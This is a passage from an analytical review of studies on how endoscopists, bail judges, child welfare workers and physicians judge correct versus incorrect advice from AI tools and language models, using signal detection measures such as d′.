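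These ratios are not acceptance rates, but it matters which is larger. If an endoscopist initially agrees with 85% of the AI's correct answers and 50% of its incorrect ones, then switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements, her odds of agreeing rise 2.2-fold when the AI is right and 3.0-fold when it is wrong. The study found the opposite pattern, with the larger rise when the AI was right. The same calculation for Maron's dermatologists gives about 2.2 and 2.5, so the endoscopists seem to have been better judges of advice.

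Some of that apparent judgment may come from reading the videos twice. An endoscopist who misread a clear lesion in the first session could correct herself in the second without help, and the AI would usually be right about such a lesion. In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, even people who had not seen the advice agreed with the AI more often when it was right. Reverberi and colleagues had no group that read the videos twice without advice, so they can't separate the effect of a second reading from the endoscopists' judgment of the advice.

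The published totals allow only a wide estimate of how well the endoscopists told correct from incorrect advice when they disagreed with the AI. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 1,524 readings, and they gave the AI's answer in the second session in 69% of these. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) reanalysed 8,619 readings from the same experiment. Their scores imply that the endoscopists were right in 6,924 readings without advice and 7,299 with it, while the AI was right in 7,461. If these are roughly the same readings that produced the 1,524 disagreements, the AI was right in about two thirds of those disagreements.

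If the endoscopists never abandoned an answer that the AI shared, they would have accepted 69% of the correct advice and 68% of the incorrect advice they had disagreed with, telling the two apart no better than chance. But they answered afresh, so some probably did abandon shared answers. If they abandoned 5% of the correct shared answers and 15% of the incorrect ones, they would have accepted 80% of the correct advice they had disagreed with and 46% of the incorrect advice. The data are public, so anyone could replace these assumptions with a direct count.

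Two other endoscopy studies give narrower estimates. Van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, had 23 endoscopists diagnose 60 polyps, each immediately before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The table's acceptance rates and d′ cover only disagreements. Most of the figures are derived from published totals, not taken from the papers' own calculations.

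| Study | Accuracy alone | AI accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberi and colleagues | 80% | 87% | 69–80% | 46–68% | 0.0–0.9 |
| Van der Zander and colleagues | 69% | 85% | 40% | 29% | 0.3 |
| Roser and colleagues | 69% | 85% | 36% | 29% | 0.2 |

In the two studies with the larger accuracy gap, endoscopists told correct from incorrect AI advice about as poorly as the dermatologists in Maron's study. They also followed the AI in only about a third of disagreements, although the AI was right in most of them.

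### How endoscopists used the AI's hesitation

Reverberi and colleagues propose that the endoscopists treated the AI like a colleague who sometimes hesitates. The software showed no confidence score, but its diagnosis could stay steady on one lesion and change or disappear on another. Endoscopists rated the AI's apparent confidence and their own, and both ratings predicted accuracy.

| Confidence | Endoscopist right, alone | AI right | Moved to AI's answer, by own confidence | Moved to AI's answer, by AI's apparent confidence |
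|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 67% | 70% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 91% | 60% | 89% |

The paper describes this as a roughly Bayesian weighing of two opinions, but the AI's apparent confidence had much more influence than the endoscopists' own. Endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements when it seemed very unsure and 89% when it seemed very sure, while their own confidence made a difference of at most 14 percentage points. Maron's dermatologists, by contrast, made little use of a displayed score, which suggests that visible wavering in the AI's output may be easier to interpret than a number.

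The endoscopists reacted to the AI's apparent hesitation more strongly than its reliability justified. Over all lesions, the AI was still right two times in three when it seemed very unsure, though probably less often when it disagreed with the endoscopist. If apparent confidence separated right from wrong advice as well in disagreements as over all lesions, an endoscopist who accepted advice at the rates in the last column and used no other clue would accept 78% of correct advice and 69% of incorrect advice, giving a d′ of about 0.3.

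The ratings may also exaggerate how much endoscopists relied on the AI's hesitation. The endoscopists rated the AI's confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis. Those who had come to agree with the AI could have remembered it as more certain than it looked, and those who still disagreed could have remembered it as less certain.

Roser and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the stability of the output itself. They called a positive prediction stable if the AI's heatmap stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds. Stable predictions accounted for 82.2% of the changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Instability was therefore a useful warning that endoscopists who made mistaken changes had often ignored.

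Van der Zander and colleagues tested a numerical score that ran from 0 (benign) to 100 (cancerous or likely to become so), so scores of 5 and 95 indicated equal confidence. Adding the score made endoscopists less likely to follow the AI, except when the score was above 60. The exception may therefore show that endoscopists took warnings of disease more seriously, rather than that they followed the AI when its confidence was high.

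### Why experts discriminated less well

Experience did not help the endoscopists judge the advice. Reverberi and colleagues call the change in the odds of a correct diagnosis "effectiveness" when the AI is right and "safety" when it is wrong. A safety value closer to 1 means that wrong advice did less harm. Experts scored 3.22 for effectiveness and 0.45 for safety, while non-experts scored 3.65 and 0.63. The confidence intervals overlap widely for effectiveness but only touch for safety, at 0.54. The main difference was therefore that wrong advice harmed experts' diagnoses more. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the most experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong advice best.

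A small part of the difference may be arithmetic. Experts probably start out right on more of the lesions that the AI gets wrong, so they have more correct answers to lose. If experts were initially right on 50% of those lesions and non-experts on 40%, and both groups then accepted 30% of the wrong advice they disagreed with, safety would be 0.54 for the experts and 0.58 for the non-experts.

Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts would rather raise a false alarm than miss an adenoma, and so accepted more of the AI's incorrect "adenoma" diagnoses. As evidence, they report that the AI's advice raised both sensitivity and specificity among non-experts but only sensitivity among experts.

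That evidence could reflect either caution or ordinary deference. In Biffi and colleagues' study, the AI detected 80.7% of adenomas and the experts 76.6%, but both correctly ruled out adenoma in almost the same share of other polyps, 87.3% and 86.6%. An expert who moved towards the AI's answers without favouring either diagnosis would therefore gain sensitivity but hardly any specificity. The non-experts scored lower than the AI on both measures, at 72.4% and 80.9%, so they could improve on both.

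The experts' unaided diagnoses do not show a special fear of missing adenomas either. They misdiagnosed 23% of adenomas and 13% of other polyps, compared with 28% and 19% for the non-experts. In signal detection terms, both groups leaned slightly towards "non-adenoma", the experts a little more than the non-experts. Experts might still become cautious after receiving "adenoma" advice from an AI, since overruling a warning can feel riskier than making the same diagnosis without one. Researchers could test this by comparing how often experts accepted wrong "adenoma" and wrong "non-adenoma" advice.

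Experts also judged advice less well than non-experts in the Barrett's oesophagus study, but for a different reason. They accepted incorrect advice about as often as non-experts did, but rejected more of the correct advice. When the AI disagreed with them, experts accepted 28% of its correct advice and 28% of its incorrect advice, while non-experts accepted 38% and 29%. The study had only a few experts, and incorrect advice contradicted them only 18 times.

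### Whether the endoscopists with AI beat the AI

Reverberi and colleagues also conclude that endoscopists and AI together did better than either alone. The advice raised the endoscopists' accuracy from 76.8% to 80.2%, but whether with it they were more accurate than the AI alone depends on how one counts undecided answers.

| How undecided answers count | Endoscopists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
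| As errors, with the AI's output as endoscopists read it | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| As errors, with the AI's output as a program read it | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| Left out | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Left out, on the same 8,619 readings (Henrique and Santos) | 84.7% | 86.6% |

The first row understates the AI's accuracy. Endoscopists found its output uncertain, or didn't notice it, for an average of 71 of the 504 lesions. When a program interpreted the same output, only about 31 lesions had no clear diagnosis. So more than half of the AI's "errors" from indecision were probably usable answers that an endoscopist had failed to read.

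Leaving out undecided answers unfairly favors the AI, because a patient still needs a diagnosis when the AI gives none. A better comparison is with a rule that uses the AI's diagnosis when it gives one and the endoscopist's own otherwise. Based on the AI's output as endoscopists read it, this rule would beat their 80.2% accuracy if they were right about more than 52% of the lesions on which the AI was undecided. That seems likely, since they were right 64% of the time even when they had very low confidence in their own diagnosis. So the endoscopists probably helped when the AI was undecided, but did more harm than good when they overrode its clear diagnoses.

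In their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues also tested having a second endoscopist, who had not seen the AI's advice, decide the cases where the first endoscopist and the AI disagreed. This was more accurate than giving the first endoscopist the advice, by 2.2 percentage points for experts and 1.1 for non-experts, though the second difference could be due to chance. It required a second opinion on about 20% of the experts' cases and 25% of the non-experts'.

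Some of the laboratory's answers may also be wrong. Biffi and colleagues found 15 polyps on which the AI and every endoscopist disagreed with the laboratory, and they suggest that mishandled tissue samples could be the reason. Those 15 are about a fifth of the AI's apparent errors. If the laboratory was wrong about them, the AI made fewer errors for endoscopists to catch than the study counted.

### Accepted and rejected advice in the clinic

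*Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports how endoscopists in Montreal used an AI during real colonoscopies. The AI labelled 754 small polyps in 367 patients as either neoplastic (an abnormal growth that could become cancer) or hyperplastic (usually harmless). Among the AI diagnoses that endoscopists accepted, 89.1% of the neoplastic labels and 68.7% of the hyperplastic ones were correct.

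The share of accepted advice that turned out to be wrong was higher for hyperplastic polyps, 31.3% against 10.9%. The abstract describes this as endoscopists accepting incorrect labels more often, but the percentages don't measure how much of the wrong advice they accepted. The difference could arise because the AI's hyperplastic labels were less reliable.

Computing discrimination also requires the number of labels that endoscopists rejected and how many of those were correct. Suppose the AI labels 500 polyps neoplastic and endoscopists accept 450 of the labels, of which 401 (89.1%) are correct. If 45 of the 50 rejected labels were also correct, endoscopists accepted 90% of the correct labels and 91% of the incorrect ones, so their discrimination was at chance level. If only 10 of the rejected labels were correct, they accepted 98% of the correct labels and 55% of the incorrect ones, a d′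 of about 1.9.

Dubois and colleagues conclude that endoscopists are biased towards diagnosing neoplastic lesions. When endoscopists wrongly rejected a hyperplastic label, 29.5% of the time they called the polyp a sessile serrated lesion, a type the AI had no label for. These lesions can become cancerous, so the error was cautious. But when they wrongly rejected a neoplastic label, they chose sessile serrated lesion only 23.4% of the time. The only other option was hyperplastic, so in most of these cases they presumably changed a correct neoplastic label to a harmless diagnosis. This fits poorly with a general preference for false alarms.

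*Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) also doesn't report how accurate the AI was when endoscopists rejected its advice. Endoscopists at the same hospital accepted the AI's diagnosis for 326 of 439 very small polyps, and 82.8% of those diagnoses were correct, compared with 76.7% for endoscopists working without AI. The comparison is biased in favor of using AI because it leaves out the 113 polyps on which endoscopist and AI disagreed, which were probably harder to diagnose. The endoscopists showed some ability to tell correct from incorrect advice only if the AI was right about fewer than 82.8% of those 113.

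## Judges and child welfare workers overriding risk scores

In the clinical studies, a laboratory test or a panel of specialists could later show who was right when an expert rejected an AI's advice. Courts often can't check this, because if a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing before trial, nobody learns whether he would have offended. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) managed to compare 62 bail judges with the algorithm that advised them despite these missing outcomes.

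The judges decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Their legal task was to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before the case ended. For each defendant they saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm was a simple points system based on age, criminal history and the current charges. Such tools are not very accurate. A review of six, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73.

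The judges often overrode the algorithm. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Some of the 12% were in jail because they had not paid the bail the judge set. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in other courts also override the scores often, and they found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

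A strict judge might see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference then reflects how the judge and the algorithm rank defendants by risk, not their leniency.

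Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so no one could observe what they would have done if released. The selection problem is that defendants with the same scores whom judges released are a poor substitute, because a judge may have jailed the others for good reasons that the data don't record.

The solution relies on the court's rota. Which judge a defendant got was close to random among people who came before the court at about the same time, so the judges saw comparable defendants. The method has five steps:

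1. Take all defendants with risk scores up to a certain cutoff. For each judge, calculate what share of them she released and what share of those committed misconduct.
2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes hidden, so this point on the line estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people in jail.
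3. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. Following all its recommendations to release, for example, would have freed 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. Releasing everyone would have led to a rate of 14.7%.
4. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from each judge's at the same release rate.
5. Estimate what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for the noise in each judge's result.

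The line doesn't have to extend far, because the most lenient judges released more than 95% of defendants. But without it, the researchers would have had to allow for anything from all of the jailed defendants offending if released to none of them doing so, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### How the judges did

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. In the abstract of the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% and 10% estimates and say that "most" judges made overrides no better than random.

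The comparison with the algorithm is much more robust than the comparison with chance, as the researchers' alternative analyses show.

| Analysis | Judges who did worse than the algorithm | Judges who did worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| Only missed court dates count | 76% | 20% |
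| Only new arrests count | 89% | 84% |

Another reason for caution about the 69% is that the estimated misconduct rate for jailed defendants is imprecise. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% had all defendants been released, then only about 9% of those in jail would have committed misconduct, and judges would have jailed the safer people. That is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate for jailed defendants could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

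A judge doesn't always do worse than an algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation in a random half of 1,891 bail cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge. But the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The study did not hold the rate of cash bail constant, so an overly strict algorithm would do badly in the comparison even if it ranked defendants well by risk. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also point out that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

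### What "no better than random" means

In the study by Angelova and colleagues, "random" means releasing defendants by lottery at the judge's own release rate. A lottery picks a cross-section of all defendants, so its expected misconduct rate is 14.7% at any release rate. A judge whose misconduct rate is higher than that does worse than the lottery. The comparison covers all her decisions, not only her overrides.

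A judge who does no better than the lottery does not necessarily have a d′ of 0. Nobody can calculate her d′ directly, because that requires knowing whether the people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Incorrect recommendations are also hard to define, because the algorithm recommends detention when the risk is high, even if misconduct is less likely than not. Of the defendants whom judges released against its advice, 71% did not commit misconduct. The other 29% did, about twice the rate among defendants released on its advice.

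An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 850 defendants, of whom 102 would offend, and detaining 150, of whom 45 would offend. A judge picks 100 people from each group at random and does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends. She still releases 850 people, but the misconduct rate rises from 12.0% to 14.1%. If "release" is correct for anyone who would behave and "detain" is correct for anyone who would offend, she accepts 85% of the correct recommendations and 60% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of 0.78. She gets this score without any insight into individual defendants, because she rejects a larger share of the recommendations to detain, which are more often incorrect.

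A judge with real insight can still do worse than the algorithm if she overrides it too often, because overrides gain less as the algorithm improves. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same information would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm from 90% to 95%.

### What set the better judges apart

Chance alone does not explain the differences between judges. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, a judge's results in the first half of their cases correlated with their results in the second half at 0.64, after correction for noise.

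To see what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as "high-skill" unless they were at least 90% sure she did worse than the algorithm. These judges handled 21% of the cases, and some of them probably did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The two groups did not clearly differ in experience or in how often they overrode the risk scores. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. This was the only clear difference among seven background characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

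The high-skill and low-skill judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the two sets of predicted decisions would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were worse. The researchers infer that the groups differed in how they used private information, such as the details of a charge or signs of mental illness.

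An out-of-state address, which says little about the risk of misconduct, reduced the chance of release by 9 percentage points with low-skill judges and 3 points with high-skill judges. A charge of violence against an adult, which predicts misconduct, mattered more to the high-skill judges. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race, than low-skill judges did. Financial resources matter because a judge who misjudges what a defendant can pay may jail a low-risk person or free a high-risk one.

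The low-skill judges also reacted more to vivid but uninformative events. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the extra strictness did not noticeably reduce misconduct among the defendants they released.

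Private information may not explain all of the high-skill judges' success. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges fell short of the algorithm by 3.5 percentage points, and adding the report's other facts to the researchers' model raised the part it explained only from 0.7 to 1.0 points. The high-skill judges also ordered supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often. If these measures prevented misconduct, some of the judges' success came from them rather than from better choices about whom to release.

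### Child welfare workers and miscalculated scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the family's administrative records. The county later discovered that a technical fault had entered zeros for some of this information, so some scores were wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the errors.

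When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. If at most half of the labels were wrong, these rates imply that workers accepted between 66% and 75% of the correct labels, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 to 0.5.

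Workers compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, they made a clear correction only in the highest range.

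The workers may not have noticed the faults in the scores. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with about 45% of all cases. If they kept judging calls as before, their decisions would often have contradicted faulty scores, whether or not they suspected a fault.

Workers may also have corrected fewer errors than it appears. A few scores changed because officials had updated the information about a family between the call and the recalculation. If investigations led to such updates, a score could have risen because a worker had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

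A technical fault like this one is probably easier to notice than a model's ordinary errors. The fault affected only the score, so a worker who opened the records and found several earlier reports about a family could see that a low score didn't fit. When a correctly calculated score turns out to be wrong, the records are often misleading, as when a family with no history of abuse harms a child a year later. A worker who reads the same records will probably make the same mistake unless the call reveals something more.

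The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one the model should have displayed, not if it fails to predict what later happened to the child. It therefore shows that workers can partly make up for a malfunctioning tool, but not that they can tell when a properly calculated score is a poor prediction.

Grimon and Mills tested a working tool in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for a randomly chosen subset of 4,681 children. The score summarised the family's past but left out the new allegation, which the teams had in front of them. The allegation was central to the decision, though having information that an AI lacks doesn't always help people use its advice, as the radiologists with clinical histories showed. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%,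 although teams did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to what had changed in the family.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the effect on injuries, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

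## Doctors checking the answers of language models

Most of the AI systems discussed so far gave experts a label, a score or a mark on an image. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its advice as text, usually with supporting findings and sometimes with references. These can help a doctor judge the answer. If the model bases a diagnosis of pneumonia on a fever the patient never had, she can spot the mistake even if she could not have made the diagnosis herself. But she also has more to check, and a wrong answer may come with a persuasive argument.

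The reasons a language model gives for its answers help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones (raising d′, in signal detection terms) only if the reasons for wrong answers look worse to her than the reasons for right ones. If both look equally good, reasons can only make her more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, which changes her response bias.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the checking into three steps. The doctor must confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the answer interprets them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from all of them and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last can take as much work as answering the question from scratch. The model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

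In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees were concerned about AI giving wrong answers confidently. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually noticeable, for instance because he sounds unsure, but an AI's may not be.

### How the models compare with doctors

Language models now diagnose difficult cases much more accurately than doctors. Medical Economics reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians, tested on 302 of those cases, were right in 15.9%. On 56 other hard cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors do far better on everyday cases, so the gap in ordinary practice is probably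 much smaller.

When a model outperforms doctors by as much as o3 did, a doctor can hardly check its answer by solving the case herself. Even if o3 had solved every case the physicians solved, their answers would have matched only about a quarter of its correct ones. In the other cases o3 solved, a doctor would have to recognise a diagnosis she had not thought of.

A language model's accuracy can also depend on the person checking its answers, because that person often describes the case to the model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports on a study in which readers of brain scans wrote down their findings for a model. The model was more accurate with more experienced readers, but they gained less from its help. A reader who overlooks a lesion leaves it out of the description, so the model may repeat the mistake.

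A doctor who tells the model what she suspects can create the same problem. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Without a clinician's input, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis on its list in 75.5% to 82.5% of runs, depending on how much reasoning it did. When the models were given a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the share of lists that included it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, even though the models were still told to do their own analysis. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but hardly at all for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning from an expert who had listed the correct diagnosis raised the share by 20.4 points on average.

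A doctor who tells a model her diagnosis before it answers can make its errors overlap more with her own. Suppose she is right in half of her cases, and the model is right 70% of the time, both when she is right and when she is wrong. She would then be right in half of the cases the model gets wrong. Now suppose she tells the model her diagnosis first, and its accuracy rises to 90% where she is right but falls to 40% where she is wrong. She would then be right in only 14% of the cases it gets wrong. The model's agreement would reassure her, even though it came partly from what she had told it.

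### Physicians given altered recommendations

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in April 2026, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

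The physicians who received error-free recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received partly wrong ones. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6). On a broader score that also covered their arguments and proposed next steps, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate how much each error lowered accuracy. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it was right in about 62% of the altered ones, a drop of 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the errors lowered the accuracy of those who consulted it by about 41 points on the altered cases.

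The physicians still seem to have rejected many of the wrong recommendations. On the same assumption, they adopted the wrong diagnosis in at most 38% of the altered cases and gave the correct diagnosis in about 90% of the unaltered ones, which would mean a d′ of at least 1.6. This estimate is rough because it uses group averages and includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

The trial did not test an AI that outperformed its users. The altered advice was right in three of six cases, while the physicians who received it were right 76% of the time. Ashoo reports that the training made no difference, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

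A working model's own errors may do less harm overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used advice from DeepSeek-R1 to classify deposits in the neck arteries from written reports. Junior physicians went from a right answer to a wrong one in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), often where the report was ambiguous, but their most common mistake fell from 88 readings to 21. Measuring how well they told correct advice from incorrect would require knowing how often the model contradicted a right answer, which the 4.1% does not show.

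A second trial suggests that physicians can use a warning about a particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's score on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, produced by three language models from different families. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

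Physicians may have improved because they followed the traffic light, rather than because they got better at judging the recommendations themselves. The warning would probably also work less well on a model's natural errors. Other models can easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but capable models tend to make the same mistakes, so all three might miss a natural one.

### False statements in a longer text

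A doctor who reads a page of medical information has to judge many statements instead of one diagnosis. Ashoo describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in text written by GPT-4o during simulated patient encounters. The clinicians noticed 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians noticed none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

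The clinicians let 84.2% of the false statements pass, so review by a junior clinician was a weak safeguard in this setting, whatever the reason. How well they could tell false statements from true ones also depends on how often they objected to true ones. If they objected to only 1% of the true statements, their d′ was about 1.3 and they were reluctant to object to anything. If they objected to 16%, they did no better than chance. The detection rate also doesn't show whether GPT-4o knew more than they did.

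People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether advice helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using an AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence on them higher than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

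### When a good argument supports a wrong answer

Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues measured how the quality of a model's reasons affects whether readers accept its advice. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers interpreted 100 chest images with help from one of two models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images, was right in 27%. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers chose from a list of diagnoses, first alone and then with the model's suggestion and reasons.

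Better reasons made readers more willing to accept both correct and incorrect suggestions. They multiplied the odds of accepting a correct suggestion by about 1.27 and the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 1.71. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, for a synovial sarcoma, but gave reasons that scored four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers accepted its diagnosis. In another case, its excellent reasons for a correct diagnosis of a fungal infection persuaded all three readers who had initially been wrong.

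For a reader who accepts 80% of correct suggestions and 40% of incorrect ones, those odds ratios mean that a one-step improvement in the reasons would raise the rates to 84% and 53% and lower d′ from about 1.1 to 0.9. Each additional step of expertise multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by 0.54, which would bring the 53% back down to 38%. Readers who were more confident in their own answers were also less likely to accept wrong advice, but this effect was weaker.

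The quality of a model's reasons can still help readers judge its advice. If correct suggestions usually come with better reasons, a reader who relies on quality will tell right from wrong advice better overall, even though it will sometimes mislead her. Readers would still accept both right and wrong advice more often when the reasons were better, as they did in this experiment. How much quality helps depends on how often wrong answers come with good reasons, which the odds ratios don't measure.

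They also do not give the acceptance rates themselves, which are needed to calculate the readers' d′. The weaker model was probably less accurate than the readers, since 27% is close to chance if a list has four options. The two set-ups also used different models, so the jump from 27% to 76% is not purely an effect of the radiologists' descriptions, although AuntMinnie's summary implies that it is.

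RT Medical recommends that radiologists record their own diagnosis before consulting a model, to preserve their confidence. All the readers in the experiment recorded theirs first, so the results do not show whether the order matters.

### When reasons seem to help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about giving reasons. In the study, 101 American radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's errors as they were.

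The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 by itself was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues also measured acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. The table shows ranges because they reported cases with correct and faulty explanations separately. For the list, a doctor accepted the advice if they gave the first diagnosis on it. The values of d′ are calculated from the published rates and cover all cases, not just disagreements.

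| Format of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 1.4–2.0 |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | −0.2–0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8–2.1 |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning accepted about as much wrong advice as those who saw only a diagnosis, and somewhat more correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors is true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests that they did not judge the answers mainly by the reasoning.

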